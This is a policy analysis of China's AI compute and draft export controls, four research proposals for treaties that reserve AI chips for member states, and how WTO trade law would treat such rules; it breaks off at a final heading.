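Estimates of China's total computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers who owns the leading chips sold in recent years. Another Epoch AI analysis uses customs and production data to track where chips have ended up since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

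| Source | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips in China, including Chinese-made ones, since 2022 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Domestic, imported, smuggled and remotely rented chips | About 14% |

In the same customs analysis, the American share is 72 per cent, about seven times China's. The rented chips in the ChinaTalk estimate are also the most exposed to the November 2026 rule on remote access.

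The gap is wider at the largest sites, which matter most for training. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

### Downloadable models and third countries

In practice, most countries mainly need to be able to use a strong model, and Chinese developers give such models away. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a government or company anywhere can run the model without owning any of the chips that trained it. An agreement restricting chips would not stop the weights from crossing borders.

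Running a large model still takes hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes 4 bits, the model occupies 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding one copy takes 18 of them, or 10 of the 144-gigabyte version of Huawei's Ascend 950. A ministry or a university could manage that, and 18 chips is well within the 1,700 a year that the Diffusion Rule let small buyers import. Serving millions of people at once would take many copies and perhaps thousands of chips.

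In a 2024 survey cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees downloadable models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain their own AI capacity, because smaller versions run on ordinary servers. But he points out that using someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train its own.

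A free model therefore replaces part of what a non-member loses, as the outside supplier does in the tipping example. The effect is strongest for a country that only wants AI for its hospitals, schools and offices. Countries that want to train frontier models or sell AI services on a large scale would still feel most of the loss. Their membership would also matter most for safety, so downloadable models weaken the inducement to join mainly for countries whose membership matters less. The exception is dangerous use, since someone planning a cyberattack may need only one copy of a model.

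### Whether the shortage gives suppliers leverage

The controls may still constrain China because catching up takes time. Chips quickly lose their value at the frontier, as Belfield argued, and Nvidia's lead is growing. Epoch AI puts the on-paper speed gap between the two companies' best chips at about 7 to 1 in 2026 and expects it to reach 17.5 to 1 in 2027. Advanced manufacturing is also slow to copy, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress thought the January rule could permit a third of that number, but the estimate indicates how valuable foreign chips would be.

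*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, takes the opposing view that controls on hardware alone would largely fail to slow China. It gives three reasons. Smugglers get some chips past the controls. Developers can get more from the same chips through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models on ordinary chips are often enough for that.

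The point about algorithms is right for a country trying to reach a fixed level of capability, because each improvement reduces the number of chips it needs. It is weaker for a country trying to keep up with the leader, since American companies can use the same improvements on seven times as much hardware. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It proposes supplementing them with limits on large training runs, on who can query powerful models and on cloud access, all coordinated among allies.

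Export controls can limit China's access to chips and still be a poor bargaining tool. China's leaders appear to accept the shortage as part of building an industry that no foreign government can cut off. The Institute for Progress has also argued that China would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold. If so, suppliers can keep China behind for several years by refusing to sell, but cannot expect it to accept inspections in return for chips. Washington's changes of policy, which Chatham House calls "inconsistent and mercurial", make such a deal harder, because after four years of them China would want strong guarantees before relying on American supply.

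### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on its own AI exports. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also lists design technology for AI chips with stacked or closely packed dies. Huawei hopes to use such designs to make up for SMIC's older process.

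AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A foreign company could therefore keep sending queries to a Chinese model in China, but a developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day of the announcement.

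Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes China's proposed revision of its export controls as routine and not directed at any country. However, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese companies warned regulators that tighter rules could limit the adoption of their products abroad.

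A country that counts on downloading the next Chinese model would depend on a licensing decision in Beijing, even if the procedure were simple. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly describe open-weight models as a fallback that is more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

### Could China supply its own group of countries?

Huawei is exploring foreign markets, including Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026), but it has few chips to spare. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

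If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would supply 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-group country. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, a tenth of Huawei's output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 24 to 36 times that quota. An agreement would therefore face little competition from Chinese chips if it took effect now, but might face a good deal if it took five years to negotiate.

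China could build a group around models and cloud services sooner, since its draft controls leave access to services open. It also has a legal basis for controlling what recipients do with what it supplies. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* describes a Chinese version of the US foreign direct product rule, under which the commerce ministry may require licences for some foreign-made goods with Chinese content or technology. If China used these powers to choose which countries to supply, two groups of suppliers could emerge, each undercutting the other's conditions for access.

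### China's charge of discrimination

China set out its objection mainly in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In it, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and condemns technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for equal rights and opportunities for every country, whatever its size or political system. China has also filed a complaint about the chip controls with the World Trade Organization.

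The complaint applies most clearly to controls that one government writes and can change alone. It may not apply to a treaty open to every state. China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has argued that non-parties should gain nothing by staying out. Its own draft controls also make it harder for China to object to technology restrictions in principle. China would have difficulty calling a members-only chip agreement an exclusive group if it had helped write the agreement, but the description would fit well if the five supplier governments wrote it first and then invited China to join.

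In its 2023 initiative, China supported discussions at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal focused on sharing technology and building skills in poorer countries. Chip suppliers would want inspections and limits on dangerous development before they gave up the power to refuse sales.

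Developing countries have backed the general message. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. However, it passed without a vote, so the United States did not oppose it either, and no country lost access to American chips by supporting it. Some developing countries have also sought access through the United States, as the United Arab Emirates did with its AI partnership.

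## Proposals to reserve chips and compute for treaty members

Researchers, not governments, have written the main proposals for an agreement that would reserve AI chips for its members. Four of these proposals, published between 2023 and 2025, would make access to chips depend on accepting rules about how AI is developed. They differ on who should judge whether a state qualifies and on whether non-members may rent the chips they cannot buy. Only one sets out in detail what would happen to a member's chips if that member left.

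### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify each state as a whole after checking whether it had adopted the agreed AI rules and could enforce them. The plan excludes systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

Members would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to such states. The import ban matters most for a country with its own chip industry, which could withstand an export ban but would still lose foreign customers. It would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers cannot inspect software the way they inspect physical goods. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this and expect governments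 would have to develop their trade controls further.

The closest model for these proposals is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but national authorities enforce the organization's standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies, so an airline's access to the largest markets depends partly on how well its government oversees it.

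To earn a certificate, a state might have to license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Licensed data centres would not be allowed to provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. A state without the staff for this could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, which would save it the cost of building a regulator and might get it certified sooner.

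### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade bans have a free-rider problem. Every member is safer if the others refuse to sell to an outsider, but each would like to make the sale itself. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the import and export bans into its own law to be certified. A state that kept trading with outsiders would then be subject to the bans itself.

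Suppose a chip-making state could earn $5 billion a year by supplying an uncertified country, and does $40 billion a year of AI trade with certified ones. If breaking the ban carries no penalty, the state gains by selling. If it could lose its certificate, and with it the $40 billion in trade, it should comply whenever it puts the chance of that loss above 12.5 per cent.

The condition also changes which governments have to organise. Usually, governments that want to punish a violator must gather support each time, and many would rather leave that to others. Here every member's law already contains the bans, so the governments that want to avoid enforcement are the ones that must gather support.

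Certification mostly shifts the free-rider problem to the decision to withdraw a violator's certificate, because members that depend on the violator's goods will object. For example, members seem very unlikely to decertify Taiwan, since doing so would cut them off from most of the world's advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could also unravel, because the departure of a few key markets might lead many others to leave. In the example, if a market accounting for $30 billion of the $40 billion in trade leaves, the chip-making state has only $10 billion at stake. It would then sell to outsiders unless it thought its chance of losing its certificate was above 50 per cent. The strict version would also be harder to launch, because it requires more of governments at the start.

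A strict rule might shut many treaty members out of trade, as the Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates. The convention obliges parties to ban Schedule 2 trade with non-parties, but a party that never passes the necessary law remains a party. Twelve years after the ban began, about 80 parties had not fully written it into their law. Under a certification rule, all of them would have lost the right to trade. Some would have hurried to legislate, but others might have left the treaty.

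Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties work best when members can enforce them through trade and financial rules. But governments may be more willing to keep commercial agreements than other kinds. If so, adding a trade ban to a safety treaty would help less than the study suggests.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk AI away from non-members. Their export controls could extend beyond chips and chipmaking machines to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

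Most states willing to accept the package could join. A central organisation would publish standards, members would put them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check the results. A state that did not comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

This proposal differs from the others in how it shares benefits. States that stand to gain most from AI would pay for programmes that help other members, especially poorer ones. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, and cash. The recipients would help write these commitments from the start.

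A country with no plans for large data centres has little use for the right to import advanced chips, so a chip rule alone gives it hardly any reason to join the treaty. Cheap access to a good model might give it a stronger reason. The ozone treaty similarly combined trade rules with money from the Multilateral Fund, and the two appealed to different countries.

O'Keefe expects the scheme to work best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects. He also points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the main material in nuclear controls, so cutting a country off from chips does more collateral damage.

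### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes tying chip exports to an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states met them. Participating states would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to states found to comply, and a state that lost access could regain it by coming into compliance. In time, the agency might also send auditors into data centres.

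The proposal gives no figure for a "large" quantity, but it would not restrict ordinary electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimated elsewhere that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

The agreement would grow out of today's export controls. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, suppliers would track who was responsible for each chip and audit a random sample. Security features built into the chips would come next, followed by a rule withholding chips from states outside the agreement.

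Belfield expects suppliers to take part mainly because they share a concern about the risks of frontier AI and would not want other states to train it without safeguards. They would also not want "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules, to undercut the suppliers' own rules. As under the ozone treaty, the threat to outsiders is more credible if members follow strict rules themselves.

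A state that met the safeguards could still train frontier models, so membership would give it access to the technology it was agreeing to regulate.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop frontier development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want to halt progress towards it for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades.

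Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that many operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection.

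Under the trade rule, authorities would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent chips located in member states, because monitors would check those chips for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option that would bar non-parties from renting chips, or even from using AI models over the internet.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and inspects data centres.

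Non-parties would risk more than lost trade. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. They could do the same to a party that cheats. Scher and colleagues count being able to own and make chips without facing such a response as an incentive to join. A government might well join for that reason alone, as Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes, and it would then be hard to tell how much the trade rule had contributed.

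They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest that the United States and China start with smaller steps, such as confidentially sharing information about powerful systems and giving notice of large training runs.

### Why the draft limits chipmaking machines more than chips

Under the draft treaty, even a sale of chipmaking equipment from one party to another would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The draft applies a more lenient presumption to chip sales between parties because, as Scher and colleagues argue, chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

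A state that imports 100,000 chips and then leaves the treaty keeps only those chips, which are ageing. If it had instead built a factory with the same yearly output, it could make a million chips over the ten years after leaving, provided it could keep the machines running without foreign parts and service. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at a level that lets parties replace worn-out chips but not build up a reserve.

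The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which makes stockpiled chips more dangerous. Belfield is less worried about stockpiling because new generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive, but that would stop being true if nobody could design new generations. A stock bought just before the restriction would stay near the frontier until it wore out. The treaty would then have to rely on the production cap and inspections, rather than obsolescence, to limit the danger from stockpiles.

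The consent rule also covers sales within a single country, so China could block new machines for a factory in Arizona, and the United States could block them for one in Shanghai. This would be a large concession by the United States, which has spent years denying China advanced chipmaking equipment without giving China any say over the American supply. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

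### A member that stocks up and leaves

A state could join, buy as many chips as it could afford and then withdraw. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require it to give up the chips. The state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would either move its large clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, to a holder approved by the council, or let inspectors verify that they had been permanently disabled.

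A government leaving in order to build its own AI would have every reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues recognise the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions. Their draft relies in the end on the threat of force. They also describe ways to make the chips themselves less useful to a state that leaves:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.
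- Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

Each of these would also give foreign governments power over a member that had done nothing wrong. After the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a country might hesitate to equip its hospitals and ministries with chips that others can switch off.

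O'Keefe sees the same danger in sharing benefits, since a member could take computing power and model weights and then defect. He wants benefits that help the recipient but are "robust to their defection". Of his own suggestions, hosted models and reserved computing capacity fit this better than cash or model weights, because members can stop providing them but cannot recover cash already spent or weights already copied.

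Under the certification scheme, a state that left would keep its chips but lose its suppliers and its customers in member states. That would hurt a country that wanted to sell AI products abroad, but would do little to stop one that wanted AI for its army.

### The charge of a permanent divide

Belfield expects critics to call his agreement an unfair division of the world, and his answer to them is incomplete. He argues that US chip controls already affect the whole market and are likely to last, so his agreement should be compared with those controls, not with free trade. Under an agreement, states would at least know how to qualify. This argument is good for a government currently disadvantaged by US licensing decisions, but weak for a country that can now buy chips without a licence.

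Trager and colleagues try to prevent the complaint through how their proposed organisation would be run. Its board would include states with and without frontier AI, and perhaps people from outside government. They suggest copying the IAEA's practice of reserving board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in the technology at the time. Those countries would have extra influence, but others could gain it by catching up.

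The treaty led by the United States and China restricts its parties more equally than the nuclear treaty does, since neither country could train models that it barred others from training. But it shares decisions much less equally, because the two countries could amend it for all parties by agreeing with each other. Other parties could make suggestions, which the council would not have to adopt.

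*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and makes most decisions by majority. Every party also has a vote in a conference that sets overall policy, as in the OPCW. This arrangement is fairer because more governments have a say, but the United States or China could be outvoted on limits to its own AI industry and might refuse to join.

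### Whether China is in or out

Belfield argues that his agreement would antagonise China less than present controls do, because it offers a way to regain access to chips. But he also thinks the International AI Agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if access to chips requires compliance with the agency's safeguards, China has no clear way to qualify from outside the agency.

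O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members. He thinks that if China builds an independent chip industry, the agreement would be much weaker without China as a member. The best time to invite China would therefore be before that happens, while it still needs foreign suppliers' chips. China's refusal to import most of the H200 chips available to it in 2026 suggests access to those suppliers may already be losing its appeal.

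The superintelligence treaty avoids this objection because China would be a founder, but it needs two rivals to agree on far more than trade. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both could attract nearly every other state. That seems plausible, because the two countries and their close partners make almost all AI chips, so an outsider would have nowhere else to buy them. But the hardest negotiation would have to come first, before there is an agreement for other states to join.

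### Smuggling

In 2024 Belfield replied to worries about smuggling by saying that most assessments found it relatively small. That reply is less convincing now, because Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

His practical remedies are still relevant. With a registry and a record of custody, investigators could trace a missing chip to the last company responsible for it. Suppliers could check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply, which would take longer than expected if the chip were farther away than its owner claims. They could also design chips that slow down or stop without a regularly renewed certificate.

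Much of this technology is unfinished. Scher and colleagues, citing an earlier study, expect it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that can withstand a capable government. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at data centres. They would also track chips from the factory onwards and halt production at any plant where chips could not be tracked.

Finding the chips already in circulation is harder. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to locate. Their limit of 16 is far below that, so in practice the treaty would depend on informers and on owners reporting themselves. A smuggler who spread chips among many small sites might escape notice, but would struggle to use them together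 to train a large model.

### When a member complies but still needs a licence

A state that joined and met every obligation might still need permission from BIS to buy American chips. Certification would protect it from the import ban, but Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that certification would probably be "a necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for exports, because existing controls also depend on other factors. A certified state could therefore be in the same position as Iran, which has accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's obligations but still faces refusals from members of the Australia Group.

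O'Keefe starts from the controls that the United States and its allies already coordinate. He suggests formal procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". These could help a compliant member if they let it challenge a refusal, rather than only letting suppliers consult one another. The Cold War export control group that he names as an early model allowed only consultation among suppliers.

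Under Belfield's plan, states that meet the safeguards "are then permitted" to accumulate large amounts of compute. The agreement granting this permission would be built on top of national export controls. BIS could therefore still refuse a compliant member a licence for reasons unrelated to AI safety, unless the supplier states also promised to grant licences to such members.

The presumption of approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the strongest promise of supply among the four proposals. It would conflict with current US policy, because China would be a party and sales to it would normally be approved. The United States would have to rewrite its export controls or keep using its veto over the technical body, and China could use its own veto in the same way. The Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential machines, would have no veto unless they joined the council.

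### How Taiwan could take part

An agreement that excluded Taiwan would not cover TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, but Taiwan could not simply sign a treaty because its statehood is disputed.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that could bring inspectors into TSMC's factories, modeled on the one that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

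Inspections would solve only part of the problem. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, the draft's rules would create a presumption against selling it the foreign chipmaking machines that TSMC depends on. Taiwan would also have no treaty obligation to withhold chips from other non-parties. The side agreement would therefore have to treat Taiwan as a party for trade in both directions, and Taiwan would have to write the restriction on chip exports into its own law.

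Because China has a seat on the council, Taiwan would need Chinese consent for each new chipmaking machine, even if it counted as a party. China claims the island, and could approve equipment for its own factories while delaying TSMC's. After the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban took effect, Taiwanese chipmakers came to depend on mainland China for certain chemicals. This draft could similarly make them depend on Beijing's approval for new machines.

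The other designs leave more room for an informal solution. Trager and colleagues propose certifying jurisdictions, and say the certifying organisation could be a private non-profit instead of a UN agency. Such a body might certify Taiwan without ruling on whether it is a state. O'Keefe would start with a supplier group, which needs no treaty, so Taiwan could follow its rules through national law. Belfield already counts Taiwan among the supplier governments whose cooperation the current controls require.

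These routes might include Taiwan but keep out China, which would be reluctant to join any organisation that gave Taiwan a status close to that of a member state. The agreement's founders might therefore have to choose between Taiwan, the largest chip manufacturer, and China, the largest customer outside the alliance.

### A Gulf state that wants 100,000 chips

Suppose a Gulf state with plenty of money and electricity stays outside the agreement and tries to buy 100,000 H100s. The order would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use. At 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Suppliers refuse the order, so the state asks to rent the same number of chips in a member country.

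| Proposal | Buying the chips | Renting them |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Refused, if members adopt the export ban | Only for licensed companies and projects |
| Chips for Peace | Refused | Refused if members extend controls to the cloud, except on terms they set |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Refused | Possible under the host country's rules |
| Superintelligence treaty | Normally refused | Allowed under monitoring, or banned under the tighter option |

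The proposals differ little on whether non-members could buy chips. Belfield mentions a partial exception in which suppliers might sell a non-member chips with restricted networking. The state could use these chips for smaller jobs, such as running trained models, but could not easily link them into one large training cluster.

The proposals differ much more on renting compute. Under the certification scheme, a Gulf company would need a licence for itself and for its project. Even then, members might refuse to import its products if it did some of the work at home in an uncertified state. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the host government would learn of the large rental and could require a risk assessment before training began. Unless the host refused to let the company take the model's weights home, the company could end up with a frontier model even though its government had accepted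 no obligations.

The superintelligence treaty can let outsiders rent compute because nobody may train a frontier model. The Gulf company could use the 100,000 chips to run existing models for millions of customers. It could train small models freely, and medium-sized ones if the American and Chinese inspectors agreed. If it tried to train a large one, the monitors should notice within hours.

If the state joined the Secure Chips Agreement, it could import the chips and train frontier models on them, provided it met the safeguards. If it joined the superintelligence treaty, it could normally import them too, but would have to keep them in an inspected data centre and obey the same training ban as everyone else. A government that wants a national frontier model would therefore gain a great deal from the first agreement but mainly ownership of chips from the second, since it could already rent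 chips for the uses the treaty allows. The tighter option would give it a stronger reason to join, but would cut off hospitals and businesses in countries that stayed out.

Under the certification scheme, the state could adopt a licensing law and ask the organisation to inspect its companies. It could then sell AI products to other members, but American suppliers might still need a BIS licence to send it chips. It would face the same uncertainty under Chips for Peace and, because it is rich, might also have to pay for poorer members' benefits.

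### What governments have proposed

None of the main government initiatives on AI contains a treaty rule reserving chips or compute for members. The US Diffusion Rule came closest, since it gave larger chip quotas to governments that signed agreements with Washington, but it was one country's regulation. Pax Silica brings together the main suppliers but does not oblige them to refuse sales to outsiders. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is mostly about sharing technology.

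Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Access to chips is not on that list. Exporters could later use the independent checks to help decide which countries to supply, if governments agreed on what the checks should measure and who would carry them out. Of the five main chip-supplying governments, the United States, Japan and South Korea belong to the G20 and the Netherlands is represented through the European Union, but Taiwan has no seat.

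## Whether world trade law would allow a members-only rule

Most states that might join an AI agreement or stay outside it belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 160 or more members have made binding promises about how they treat one another's trade. An AI agreement could not cancel those promises to a state that had not signed it, so a WTO member that was refused chips could file a complaint, and a panel of trade experts could rule on it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services such as cloud computing.

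### What governments have promised about exports

Under Article I of the GATT, if a WTO member's export rules give an advantage to goods going to one country, it must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods going to every other member. Selling H100s freely to parties and refusing them to non-parties looks like a breach.

Article XI of the GATT forbids WTO members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another through quotas, licences or other measures, although they may tax exports. Licensing can break this rule even if officials approve some sales. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had restricted chip exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 another panel ruled against India's discretionary import licences because officials' power to refuse them was itself a restriction on trade.

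Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, thinks a breach is less certain than the wording suggests. No panel has decided whether security-based export controls violate either article, and the United States could argue that Article XI's reference to licences covers only those that share out a quota. But under WTO guidance, members are to report all their trade restrictions, including those required by other treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, and to name the WTO provision that justifies each one. A chip ban would therefore need a WTO defence even if another treaty required the ban.

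A WTO panel on China's raw-material exports accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that WTO rules allow, but not if officials have undefined discretion to refuse them. Published conditions for chip sales would therefore be legally safer than the case-by-case judgement that BIS prefers.

### Renting chips to outsiders

A ban on renting compute to non-parties would probably be easier to defend than a ban on selling them chips. The equal-treatment rule in the GATS protects other members' services and service suppliers, not their customers. If the United States stopped Amazon from renting chips to a company in a non-party state, the supplier would be American and only the customer would be foreign. The GATS also has no equivalent of GATT Article XI, which sets a general limit on export restrictions.

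A non-party would have a stronger case if members shut its own cloud companies out of their markets, as they might under the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI, since governments have made no specific commitments on it, but they assume it does because of earlier WTO rulings on new technologies.

### The necessity test

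Both agreements have general exceptions, which include measures necessary to protect human life or health. Trager and colleagues list four things that panels weigh in deciding whether a measure is necessary:

- the importance of the interest it protects
- how much it contributes to protecting that interest
- how much it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

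They expect a rule on AI to pass the first part easily, given the risks to public safety. It is harder to prove that the rule would help reduce those risks. A country that makes its own chips or smuggles in large numbers of foreign ones could argue that the ban does little to reduce the danger. Suppliers could reply that the ban also leads states to accept safety rules, but the chemical treaty offers only weak evidence for that.

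A complete ban is the most restrictive measure available, so the case would probably depend on whether less restrictive alternatives would be adequate. A non-party could offer end-use certificates, accept chips with restricted networking, or ask to rent monitored chips in a member state. Suppliers could answer that certificates are too weak for chips, which buyers can easily repurpose. They would find it harder to explain why a hospital that only wants to run a finished model could not rent monitored chips.

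### What discrimination means in trade law

A measure that passes the necessity test still falls outside the general exceptions if a government applies it in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to a disguised restriction on trade.

A government may treat two countries differently if a difference between them explains why and is connected to the purpose of the measure. This test is narrower than the complaint that Iran and China make about technology controls. Whether inspectors can enter a country's data centres is clearly connected to AI safety, while whether the country is a military ally is much less so. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been hard to defend under this test, because it put Spain in the top group and Portugal in the middle one without identifying anything that Portugal had failed to do.

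### The security exception and the 2019 ruling

Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of law-school materials, reproduces the equivalent list from a later WTO agreement. The action may:

- relate to nuclear materials
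- relate to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
- take place in war or another "emergency in international relations"

A separate clause covers a state's obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. It gives some support to chemical export controls, because Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have them. Nuclear suppliers can use the clause on nuclear materials. No Security Council resolution requires export controls on chips, and the nuclear materials clause does not cover chips.

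A panel first interpreted Article XXI in April 2019, in *Russia—Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that only Russia could judge its own security needs, and that the panel therefore had no power to review the restrictions.

The panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia. It held that it had the power to decide whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. Russia could then largely define its own security interests and choose how to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures were plausibly connected to those interests.

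The United States had told the panel that no legal criteria exist for judging what a country considers essential to its security. It has kept to this position, telling China in January 2023 that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. The argument succeeded in 1949, when GATT governments voted 17 to 1 to reject Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing, without deciding whether the licensing broke Article I.

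Later panels have reviewed security claims more strictly. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, which excused measures that kept Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster pirating a Qatari network's programmes. In December 2022 the United States lost cases on its steel and aluminium tariffs and on its labelling of goods from Hong Kong. In the labelling case, the panel said that an emergency requires "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states" or other international actors.

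### Why the security defence fits some outsiders better than others

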